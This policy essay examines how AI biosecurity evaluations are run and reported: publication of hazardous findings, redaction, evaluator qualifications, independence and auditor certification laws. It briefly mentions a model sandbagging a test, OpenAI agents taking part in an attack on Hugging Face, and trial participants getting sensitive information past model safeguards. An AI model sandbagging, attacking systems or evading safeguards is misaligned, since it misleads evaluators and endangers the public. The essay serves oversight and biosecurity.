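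Withholding dangerous information can also hide mistakes. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use this case to argue that existing security practices handle dangerous biological information poorly. They advise researchers to look for hazards before the work begins, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and release it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

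Deciding what to publish about a test of an AI system means asking who could act on each piece of information. Any attacker could use a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, but usually only the developer can fix the fault, so the developer should hear about it first. An attacker learns much less from a benchmark score, and publishing it may prompt governments and DNA-synthesis companies to take precautions.

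### Dangerous details and unwanted attention

Some information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, is dangerous because of its details. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to a powerful idea creates risk, even if the idea is already public.

Redaction works fairly well for keeping dangerous instructions from attackers, but badly for attention hazards, which are findings that show attackers what to pursue. Even if a team deletes the steps of a protocol, an attacker can learn where to start from a paper reporting that chatbots are especially helpful with one kind of weapon. To reduce this hazard, the team has to describe the finding more vaguely, show it to fewer people or not publish it.

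How much danger a paper adds depends on what people already know. Newspapers have reported for years that AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, so another paper making that general point adds little. A finding about a specific model, pathogen or stage of an attack adds more.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that each citation of an already public hazard may seem nearly harmless, but that together these citations make dangerous technical details easy for everyone to find. For that reason, one of its paragraphs deliberately has no citations, so readers cannot easily check that paragraph.

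### The rules in use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three groups: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 things a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. SecureBio's published rules for its own assessments expand on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives general advice as part of a series by an international network of government evaluators.

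| Rules | The public | Other evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Purpose, broad method, main results and limitations, and usually the model's name and a sample task | Detailed methods and analysis, full attack scenarios, and private question sets if they need them | The same, plus a model's specific weaknesses if an agency needs to act on them |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | All 28 items, without hazardous details | The missing details, if the evaluator is vouching for the report | The same, since a government safety institute could do the vouching |
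| SecureBio | Tests run, settings, results and the effect of any redactions | Some tests, shared with collaborators | No separate rule, though officials may advise on redactions |
| ISED | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Sensitive details, for trusted bodies that need them | The same, including ways around safeguards |

The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so creates no hazard, whereas ISED, the Canadian ministry, would publish as much as possible and withhold details only for a reason. ISED's default is better for most material, because a company that must be highly confident that publication is harmless can nearly always find a doubt, and it may have commercial reasons to look for one. The Forum's default is better for the few details that could contribute to a pandemic, because nobody can take them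 back once they are published.

Another disagreement is about elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for example by improving their prompts or giving the model tools. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. A company has to describe this work in detail to earn full marks under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, although it can show the sensitive parts to an outside body instead. The Frontier Model Forum would keep most of this detail within trusted networks. It acknowledges that many experts want the detail made public, and suggests that companies could publish the number of hours spent or the general approach.

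Elicitation matters most when a company claims that its model cannot do something dangerous. Describing the elicitation techniques is also less risky in that case because they did not produce a dangerous answer, although they might work on a stronger model. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness for such claims, and they are right.

The Forum also lets several items move between tiers depending on the result. For example, if a test finds a weakness that could greatly increase the risk of an attack, the company should not reveal which model has it. But if a company names its model whenever the results are good, readers can guess that an unnamed model probably did badly. The public would also see detailed evidence about safe models and only vague statements about dangerous ones. A team can avoid most of these problems by deciding before the test what it will publish regardless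 of the result, with an exception for unfixed faults.

Under the Forum's approach, a company may share a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. A set period makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since it gives the company a deadline. It makes much less sense for a model that anyone can download, because the weakness may be just as useful to an attacker a year later.

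### Who controls the redactions

A developer allowed to delete anything it calls hazardous could also delete findings that embarrass it. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. To decide what is hazardous, SecureBio uses a reference called the BioTIER refusal set, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects the report's conclusions.

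Every evaluator should adopt that last rule, because it takes almost no effort and lets readers know whether the missing material matters. But the rules have gaps. SecureBio can skip the outside consultation if the material is in the refusal set, and it judges for itself whether its redactions matter. The published rules also don't specify who would settle a dispute over whether an unfavourable finding contains business secrets.

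*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a company leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report. If the body confirms only that it received a file, it has not vouched for anything. It should describe what it examined, state whether it agrees with the company's conclusion and confirm that the company did not edit its words.

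This standard covers only how clearly a company reports its tests. A company could earn full marks for describing a bad test thoroughly, so a perfect mark is not evidence that a model is safe.

Sharing with "trusted" bodies also leaves many people out. ISED gives members of the international evaluation network as examples of institutions that could receive methods for bypassing safeguards. The network, NAAIMES, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (NAAIMES, 2026). China is not a member, and neither are most of the countries that an epidemic would reach. Health ministries in countries outside the network may learn only what evaluators publish.

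### The argument for informed openness

The trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, which found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology tasks, is a good test of these rules. Zhang and colleagues concede that their paper creates an attention hazard, because it shows that people with little training can get expert-level help from a model. They argue that the principle of "informed openness" justifies publication, but they do not define it. For support, they cite a 2023 report by the U.S. biosecurity advisory board and, oddly for a decision about biological weapons, a UNESCO guide to generative AI in education and research.

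The researchers argue that concealing the result would hide a fast-changing risk and slow the development of rules, training and access controls. Publishing it, they say, gives the biosecurity community time to prepare safeguards before these abilities become widespread. They add that the paper contains no operational detail that could help someone cause harm.

This shows that it would be wrong to hide the result from everyone, but not that everyone needs it. Governments write the rules, developers build the safeguards, and biosecurity specialists advise both. The paper's main demand is that governments and developers either show that AI models do not make dangerous biology much easier or add far stronger protections before wide release. The researchers could have sent all these people a private report, but their argument only compares publishing the result with concealing it. The Forum's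 middle tier is meant for this kind of limited sharing.

The case for publishing the main result is stronger. Private warnings are easy to ignore, especially for a developer who would have to pay for stronger safeguards, and voters and journalists cannot press for action on a finding they haven't heard of. A private report would also miss many of the organizations involved in biosecurity, because there is no complete list of them and they include hospital laboratories, DNA-synthesis companies and health ministries around the world.

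Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. For example, the paper presents an odds ratio as a gain in accuracy, but readers can catch the error because the paper also gives the underlying rates. An official who received only the headline figure privately would have overestimated the effect.

The added hazard was probably modest. An earlier benchmark study, which Zhang and colleagues cite, had already found that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Anyone looking for an AI model to help with virology could have concluded from that study that the model would be useful.

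These points support publishing the main result, the study's method and the limitations, but not everything else in the paper. The abstract also reports that most participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Under the Forum's tiers, evidence that a model can be exploited should be shared only within trusted networks, even if the report names neither the model nor the way to exploit it. The paper names the main models but doesn't describe how to get past their safeguards, and an attacker could have tried most of the models himself. Even so, the abstract should have left this finding out, because it is the one most likely to encourage an attacker and the participants' notes are weak evidence for it.

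The paper's idea of deterring misuse with false answers will also work less well on attackers who have read about it. The researchers could have sent this suggestion to developers privately without weakening the paper.

Their ethical statement mentions no approval to publish from anyone outside the two organisations, whereas Active Site's advisory board had to authorise the release of its results. An outside reader might have approved publishing the main finding but questioned publishing the other two.

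### One benchmark under the four sets of rules

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an AI model's performance on a version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with 100 written questions about laboratory work with pathogens. Biosecurity experts selected these pathogens for their potential use in weapons. A company with a score on such a test also has sample questions, the full question set and the answers, and should treat each differently when deciding what to publish.

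All four sets of rules would normally make the score public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for the number of questions and test runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a human score for comparison or a reason for leaving one out. Uncertainty matters even with 100 questions. In an example from ISED, a model that gets 83 of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Experts scored 31% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but the company should check that those experts answered the same version of the test.

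Details about a test's scope are also harmless and useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports results on another benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, and explains that the model answered only 107 of the 279 questions because the rest require images. It warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

If the score crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would accept a report that gave little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding the score seems too cautious, because a single percentage contains no instructions. The company should publish the score but leave out which topics the model handled best. SecureBio reports only overall statistics, partly so that developers cannot train their model on the questions it failed.

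The Forum asks for one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for a sample answer and a note on whether the question is typical of the test. Its model example blacks out the pathogen and nearly all of the answer, but states how long the missing passages are and how hard the question is compared with the others in the test.

Removing the pathogen's name may not be enough in this case, because a specialist might recognise it from the laboratory method. ISED suggests synthetic examples, which would be safer. The company could write a question about a harmless organism and have an outside expert confirm that it is about as hard as the real ones. Every company that uses the benchmark should publish the same example. If 20 companies each published a different real question, a fifth of the test would be public.

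None of the rules would require the company to publish **the full question set**. The Forum would limit it to developers, evaluators and national-security bodies that need it to make a decision, and ISED would vet the recipients. SecureBio withholds some questions in each test from everyone outside the organisation. It compares models' scores on the withheld and shared questions, because a model that does much better on the shared ones may have seen them in training.

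A company that keeps test questions secret should state whether it does so to protect the test or to protect the public. Even harmless questions can become useless once they are online. Some participants in the Scale AI trial found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. When a test is retired, the company can publish questions it withheld only to protect the test, but not hazardous ones.

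**The answers** should go to the fewest people, because they would help a novice tell good advice from bad. SecureBio withholds solutions and scoring information for its private tests even from the companies whose models it assesses. But mistakes in the answers would make the score wrong, so someone independent has to check them. The company can publish who wrote the answers, what qualifications they had and how reviewers handled disagreements without printing an answer. A government institute with its own access to the model could then run the test again and announce whether it got a similar score.

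## Who is qualified to run the tests

People who call an evaluator "qualified" may mean that the team knows the biology, knows how to test AI systems, keeps dangerous material secure, has the legal right to do the work, or is independent of anyone who wants a particular result. Few teams meet all five requirements on their own. A virologist may know which answers are dangerous but get a misleadingly low score from an AI model because she doesn't know how to prompt it. An AI engineer may get the model's best answer and not notice that it is wrong. The new state laws on AI auditors cover some of the five requirements, but none of the laws mentions biosecurity expertise by name.

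### Biological expertise

Testers need biological expertise to avoid measuring the wrong thing. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might show that a model could help someone make a weapon or only that it knows general microbiology. Telling the difference requires someone who knows the laboratory work. Biologists also have to grade answers that look plausible and decide which parts of a transcript are hazardous enough to restrict.

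A biology degree is weak evidence of this expertise because the field is so broad. Someone who designs DNA on a computer may never have grown a virus, and an excellent virologist may never have thought about how an attacker would use her work. It would be more informative to give candidates harmless answers, some with planted errors, and see who catches the errors. The team could also explain to an outside specialist why it chose to test one stage of an attack and not another. A team that understands microbiology but not misuse would probably struggle with this.

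### Skill in testing AI systems

Testers need skill mainly to avoid producing a low score that is falsely reassuring. Small choices can matter. For example, NTI notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that published results don't always include the setting.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators step-by-step advice on automated tests. They should decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and record every change they make to improve a model's performance. If an AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. In a biology test, the people making those judgements have to be biologists, so the team needs skills in both AI testing and biology.

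Few people are expert in both biology and engineering, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Most teams will have to pair biologists with engineers, which works only if they talk throughout the test. An engineer working alone might spend a week on prompts that produce longer answers without noticing that the biology in them has got worse.

A client can check a team's testing skill by asking it to rerun a published benchmark and seeing whether its score roughly matches the published one. For a harder check, the client could give the team a model with a harmless ability that appears only when the model is prompted well, and see whether the team finds it.

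### Security and vetting

An evaluator may hold dangerous questions, answer keys, transcripts and access to a model that has no safeguards. Good security protects these from thieves, and vetting is meant to keep out staff who would misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors must "demonstrate their capacity to responsibly handle privileged access before receiving it". Assessors could do this by hiring someone to try to break into their systems, showing who can open each file, and rehearsing what they would do after a leak.

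Small teams without secure facilities of their own can work at a developer's or government's secure site, but the host may be able to watch the test and learn which questions the team plans to ask next. A team working on a developer's computers should at least keep its answer key somewhere else.

Background checks can miss dangerous employees as well as dangerous trial participants. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a U.S. Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before he could be tried. He had passed the checks required to work there. Evaluators should therefore also limit what any one person can do, for example by requiring two people to approve any copying of a modified model and ending each person's access when their part of the work is over.

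SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. Every evaluator should have such a rule, although following it may be expensive for a small group that depends on one client.

### Legal authority

The United States does not require a license to test AI models on biology, and asking a chatbot about a virus is normally legal. Evaluators need permission mainly for handling dangerous pathogens and for sharing controlled technology with people from other countries.

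A U.S. laboratory must generally register with the federal government before it holds select agents (listed pathogens and toxins), and the FBI screens the people who will have access. A developer cannot transfer its registration to a contractor. U.S. criminal law also forbids possessing a biological agent as a weapon, or in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Calling the work an "evaluation" does not settle whether its purpose is peaceful. If a test requires a hazardous agent, the team should record why and make as little as possible.

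Export rules can apply even to a team that does no laboratory work. Under U.S. law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Research that a team intends to publish is generally exempt. A university group could lose this exemption by signing a contract that lets a company keep the results secret, and sharing controlled technology with the group's foreign students could then count as an export.

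The working group that NTI runs with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, avoids much of this difficulty by discussing only information already lawfully public. Its members may not exchange private test questions, model weights or technical data, and each remains responsible for following the law. Under these rules, Chinese and American evaluators should find it easier to compare methods, but they can't check one another's private tests, which are often the most important.

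*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice. Testers who handle pathogens should still need a permit to do so, because good intentions do not ensure that their laboratory is safe.

A team can show legal authority by listing the permits it holds, naming the person responsible for each and getting written advice before it works across borders. SecureBio states that it takes legal advice on export controls and other applicable laws. Evaluators who only ask a public chatbot harmless questions need much less than this.

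### Independence

Independence protects against testers who want a particular result. Rumman Chowdhury, the keynote speaker at a Stanford workshop on outside evaluations, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Hiring an outside tester removes part of this problem, but the company may still choose the tester, pay for the work and decide how much of the model the tester sees.

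Members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote a standard called AEF-1 to deal with these pressures. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it follows the standard:

- It chooses the methods, and it controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work.
- It reports whether it received funding for each assessment. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments.
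- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate.

These are good rules, and outsiders can check the disclosures, but evaluators still have an incentive to please their clients. A company that dislikes a report can pay the full fee and never hire the evaluator again. Evaluators could reveal this pressure by publishing the share of their income that comes from each developer. SecureBio also mentions no outside body, in its account of the standard, that checks whether members follow it.

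An evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating for tools as well as money. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR's main tool was a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, and a nonprofit might not have been able to afford the investigation without the free access.

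Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. An evaluator paid from the fund would be less afraid of losing one client. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund and provide the initial money. That would be convenient, but it would let an industry body influence who gets paid to test its members. The companies could instead contribute the money and let people outside the industry choose the evaluators.

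Evaluators can also have reasons to want alarming results. A group that builds biosecurity tests will find it easier to raise money if people think the danger is serious, and a donor worried about AI may be pleased to see those worries confirmed. Disclosure rules should therefore cover donors as well as developers. Setting the method and the threshold for concern before anyone sees a score also helps limit this bias.

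### What current standards ask for

Some of the main documents explain how to run a test, while others describe who should run it or how much outsiders can rely on the result.

| Document | Central requirement | Main gap for biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | "We retain autonomy in deciding the methods of the assessment" | No stated test of biological expertise |
| *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Automated scores "validated against human judgements on a representative sample" | Does not cover expert assessment, red teaming or uplift trials |
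| *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum) | "Domain expertise appropriate to the risks being evaluated" | No way to certify that expertise |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) | "genuinely independent third parties, free from commercial or political influence" | Biology is not among the general areas of expertise it lists |
| EU code of practice | Valid, reproducible tests, and outside evaluators who know the risk | Leaves much of the detail about access open |

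The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to describing all the qualifications an evaluator needs. It asks for biosecurity expertise in tests of biological risks, along with rigorous methods, security and independent judgement. However, it presents these as practices its member companies follow or have considered, not as a binding standard, so a company could agree with all of them and still hire an unsuitable team.

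The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the ability under test and not a flaw in the procedure) and external validity (the result holds outside the test), and to be reproducible by other people. Signatories are expected to use outside evaluators with significant expertise in the relevant risk, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and cannot find any. Such people are scarce, so companies may use that exception often.

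Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

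An outside team might test a chatbot over an internet connection and find that it gives little help with virology. At a low level of assurance, the team has to trust that it tested the same model the company plans to release. At a higher level, the team could ask the same biology questions but also check the company's records and interview the engineers to verify this.

The assurance levels measure how much the auditors can verify, and a high level would not make up for flawed biology in the test. A team with complete access to a company's files could still write questions that have nothing to do with the obstacles an attacker would face. A report on a biological test should state the assurance level and, separately, who judged the science.

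Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This matters especially for biological tests because a developer may give a model new tools or loosen its safeguards a week after the evaluation ends.

### Developers, independent groups and governments

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it during training, long before an outsider could. They can also discuss a dangerous answer with the people who can fix it. But their company loses money if the result delays a release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer's own staff can sometimes provide an independent assessment if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. That separation would help them catch technical mistakes, but their company would still have a financial interest in the result.

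Independent groups can be more sceptical, but they often have too little access to make use of that scepticism. METR said the set-up for its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", according to Future of Life Institute (2026). METR also noted that it had limited access to information about the model. A model that sandbagged in a biological test, deliberately performing below its ability, could look safe despite having dangerous capabilities.

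The Frontier Model Forum would give evaluators only the minimum information they need, while Brundage and colleagues want access to be "deep" as well as secure, including training records and staff interviews where the audit calls for them. The Forum's rule makes sense for model weights, because an evaluator can usually test a model without holding a copy, but it works badly if the developer alone decides what the evaluator needs. The evaluator should request the access it needs and publish any refusal, and the developer can then defend its reasons.

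Government laboratories may have cleared staff, registered facilities and intelligence about real attackers. Developers often cannot get the data needed to test models on classified subjects. Governments can also have legal powers that no private group has. The Future of Life Institute describes powers for the European Commission that include every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

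The public usually learns less about government tests. In September 2026, a coalition wrote to President Trump asking his administration to publish a voluntary federal framework for reviewing advanced AI models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In the letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the coalition objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The coalition has a strong case, because although the government has to keep some test questions secret, it could publish who may run the tests, how it chooses the testers and what happens after a bad result.

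A government may also have a stake in the outcome, because it might want its country's AI industry to succeed or want to use the model for defence. Security clearances protect secrets but don't correct that bias.

The developer, an independent group and a government laboratory should all test a model that might help with a serious biological attack. The developer can test early and often, the independent group can check the most important findings with its own methods, and the government laboratory can handle anything that needs classified information or registered facilities. The Frontier Model Forum points out that similar conclusions from different methods deserve more confidence. But there are so few specialists that the same person might write questions for all three. Each tester should disclose in its report any questions or experts it shares with the others, so that readers don't mistake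 one person's opinion for three independent ones.

### Academics, students and hackathon entrants

Much useful criticism comes from people who would fail strict vetting or refuse it. Academics may want to publish their findings without a company's permission. Students often have time to try ideas that a busy contractor would skip. At a hackathon, where people build or test software over a day or a weekend, dozens of strangers may find faults that one team missed.

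Informal tests can be careless. The MIT class exercise, for example, had no comparison group. Hackathon entrants may know little about biosecurity, use their own laptops and take all their work home afterwards. The organisers would then have no practical way to recover a hazardous transcript.

Evaluators should vet people according to how hazardous the material they will handle is. Anyone should be able to check the statistics in a published report, write questions about harmless organisms or examine whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. A supervised student might help test a model's general laboratory knowledge. Only a few vetted people who need them should have access to complete sets of hazardous questions or to models without safeguards.

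Strict vetting has drawbacks even for that small group. It may exclude foreign researchers, people with old convictions and anyone who refuses to sign a broad confidentiality agreement. A developer could also use security as an excuse to keep out someone whose earlier work embarrassed it. But a single malicious insider could do enormous harm, while a critic who is refused one set of files can still criticise the published method. That is a good reason to be strict, provided that the decision-maker explains each decision and the applicant can appeal to someone outside the company.

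New evaluators could begin with existing automated tests, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects to be among the first that new groups run. Many use harmless questions, and a group can check for mistakes by comparing its scores with published ones. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret the results, so a student group that gets a high score should consult a specialist before announcing that a model is dangerous.

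Hackathon organisers should have a biosecurity specialist approve the tasks beforehand. They should forbid attempts to obtain hazardous instructions, provide a private way to report faults and give no prize for the most alarming answer. A contest to find grading mistakes on harmless questions would be just as useful and much easier to run safely.

Some professional forums are also hard to join. NTI convenes a working group of evaluators that is invitation-only, does not publish its membership and lets participants use what they hear without naming the speaker. Interested people can contact NTI, which arranges a call to decide whether they are suitable. Privacy may help evaluators admit that a test failed. But the group is preparing a reporting template and a classification of biological tests that could influence the whole field. It could publish drafts for anyone to comment on, so that outsiders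 could improve the work while the discussions stayed confidential.

### Who could certify an evaluator

The United States has no recognised certificate for people who test AI systems for biological threats. The NTI group will not certify evaluations of individual models. Two states have passed laws about people who audit AI companies, but an audit of a company's compliance is different from a test of what its model can do.

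California's law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Running a virology benchmark for a developer would probably not count by itself, although an auditor might review such a test while checking whether the company followed its own safety rules.

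Registration is fairly weak evidence that an auditor is qualified. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, among other things. The registry has to warn readers that registration is not a state endorsement. The conduct rules are more useful because they bar auditors from reviewing their own work or seeking a job with the client during the audit, and require their reports to describe any serious gaps in the access they had.

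The California law comes closest to requiring biosecurity competence in a clause that says the members of an audit team must together have "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". If the audit covers how a company tests for biological threats, the clause could reasonably be read to require someone who understands biosecurity. But the auditor makes that judgement first, and the state may learn of a mistake only if someone complains. Licensed accountants can satisfy the clause by following their own profession's standards, which also require competence but were not written with biosecurity in mind.

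The law sensibly requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. But if an auditor of biological tests copied dangerous transcripts into its files, it might have to store them for a decade, when deleting them early would be safest. Auditors could avoid this by inspecting such material at the developer's site and keeping only a description of what they saw. The state agency that runs the registry could confirm in its regulations that a description is enough.

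A companion California law lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must develop the criteria by 1 January 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Universities and nonprofits can apply. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law does not require developers to use a designated organisation.

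An early version of this bill would have required applicants to explain how they would address biological threats, among other dangers, but the final law does not. The agency could still restore the idea, since it must consult experts and set the criteria. It could offer a separate designation for biological testing, so that an organisation skilled in checking hiring software for bias would not appear equally qualified to judge a virology test.

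Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

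The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The act does not mention biosecurity expertise, although one of the dangers it covers is expert-level help with biological weapons.

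In practice, an Illinois auditor may need a biologist. The act excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. To check a developer's assessment, the auditor would have to know whether a model's answer repeated a textbook or solved a problem that the textbook left out. An accountant could confirm that the developer met to discuss this, but could not judge whether its conclusion was right.

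The Illinois audit checks whether the developer complied with the act, so it does not require the auditor to test the model again. The developer must report how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it could pass the audit after truthfully reporting that no outsider had run a biological test.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and the reported terms do not include biosecurity expertise.

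Brundage and colleagues propose a better model, an accreditation programme with tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, which could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. An organisation that lacks some of the expertise could hire a subcontractor or form a consortium. An auditing firm could then check a developer's procedures while a biosecurity group judged the science.

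A biosecurity endorsement should test people on the work they will do. Candidates could grade answers that contain planted errors, identify hazardous passages in a mock transcript and explain what a low score would and would not show. The endorsement should expire after a few years, because both the models and the biology will change. Public health agencies and biodefence laboratories would be better placed to run it than AI companies, which would be choosing their own examiners.

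Certification could also do harm. If only three firms were certified, developers would wait or release models untested, and the firms might become too close to their clients. For the first few years, it would be better to require certified evaluators only for the most hazardous tests and let other groups continue running harmless ones.

### Three teams compared

The table lists the most likely strengths and weaknesses of three kinds of team: a university virology group that wants to test a public chatbot, a small contractor that a developer has hired to test an unreleased model without safeguards, and the developer's own evaluation team. Individual teams will differ.

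| Requirement | University group | Contractor | Developer's own team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological expertise | Strong in its own speciality | Depends on who does the grading | Often needs outside specialists |
| Skill in testing AI systems | May underestimate the model | Can be shown by past tests | Strong, with the best knowledge of the model |
| Security and vetting | Shared networks and frequent changes of staff | Must prove itself before getting access | Good at protecting models, perhaps less used to hazardous biology |
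| Legal authority | May have permits and an export-control office, but secrecy can cause problems | Needs its own permits | Has lawyers, but perhaps no registered laboratory |
| Independence | Good, unless the developer funds the group | Depends on contract terms and future work | Weak |

The university group is qualified to test the public chatbot with harmless questions now, as long as someone who knows how to test AI models joins it. Although its professor is a distinguished virologist, the group should not accept a hazardous question set until it has separate storage, a list of the people allowed to see the questions, and advice on whether its foreign students could take part.

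Whether the contractor is qualified depends on its staff and its contract. The developer should ask for the names and experience of the people who will grade the answers, since a firm's reputation may rest on someone who has left. The contract should let the contractor choose its methods, publish its main findings and be paid regardless of what it finds. If the contractor also wrote the developer's original question set, it should not judge the quality of that set. California's registry law applies the same principle to auditors.

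The developer's own team should run the first tests, because it can find problems early and has the least need to send a dangerous model to another organisation. It can bring in biologists to fill gaps in its knowledge. Even with that expertise the team is not independent, so when a result would decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release, someone outside the developer should check the test and have the right to publish a disagreement.
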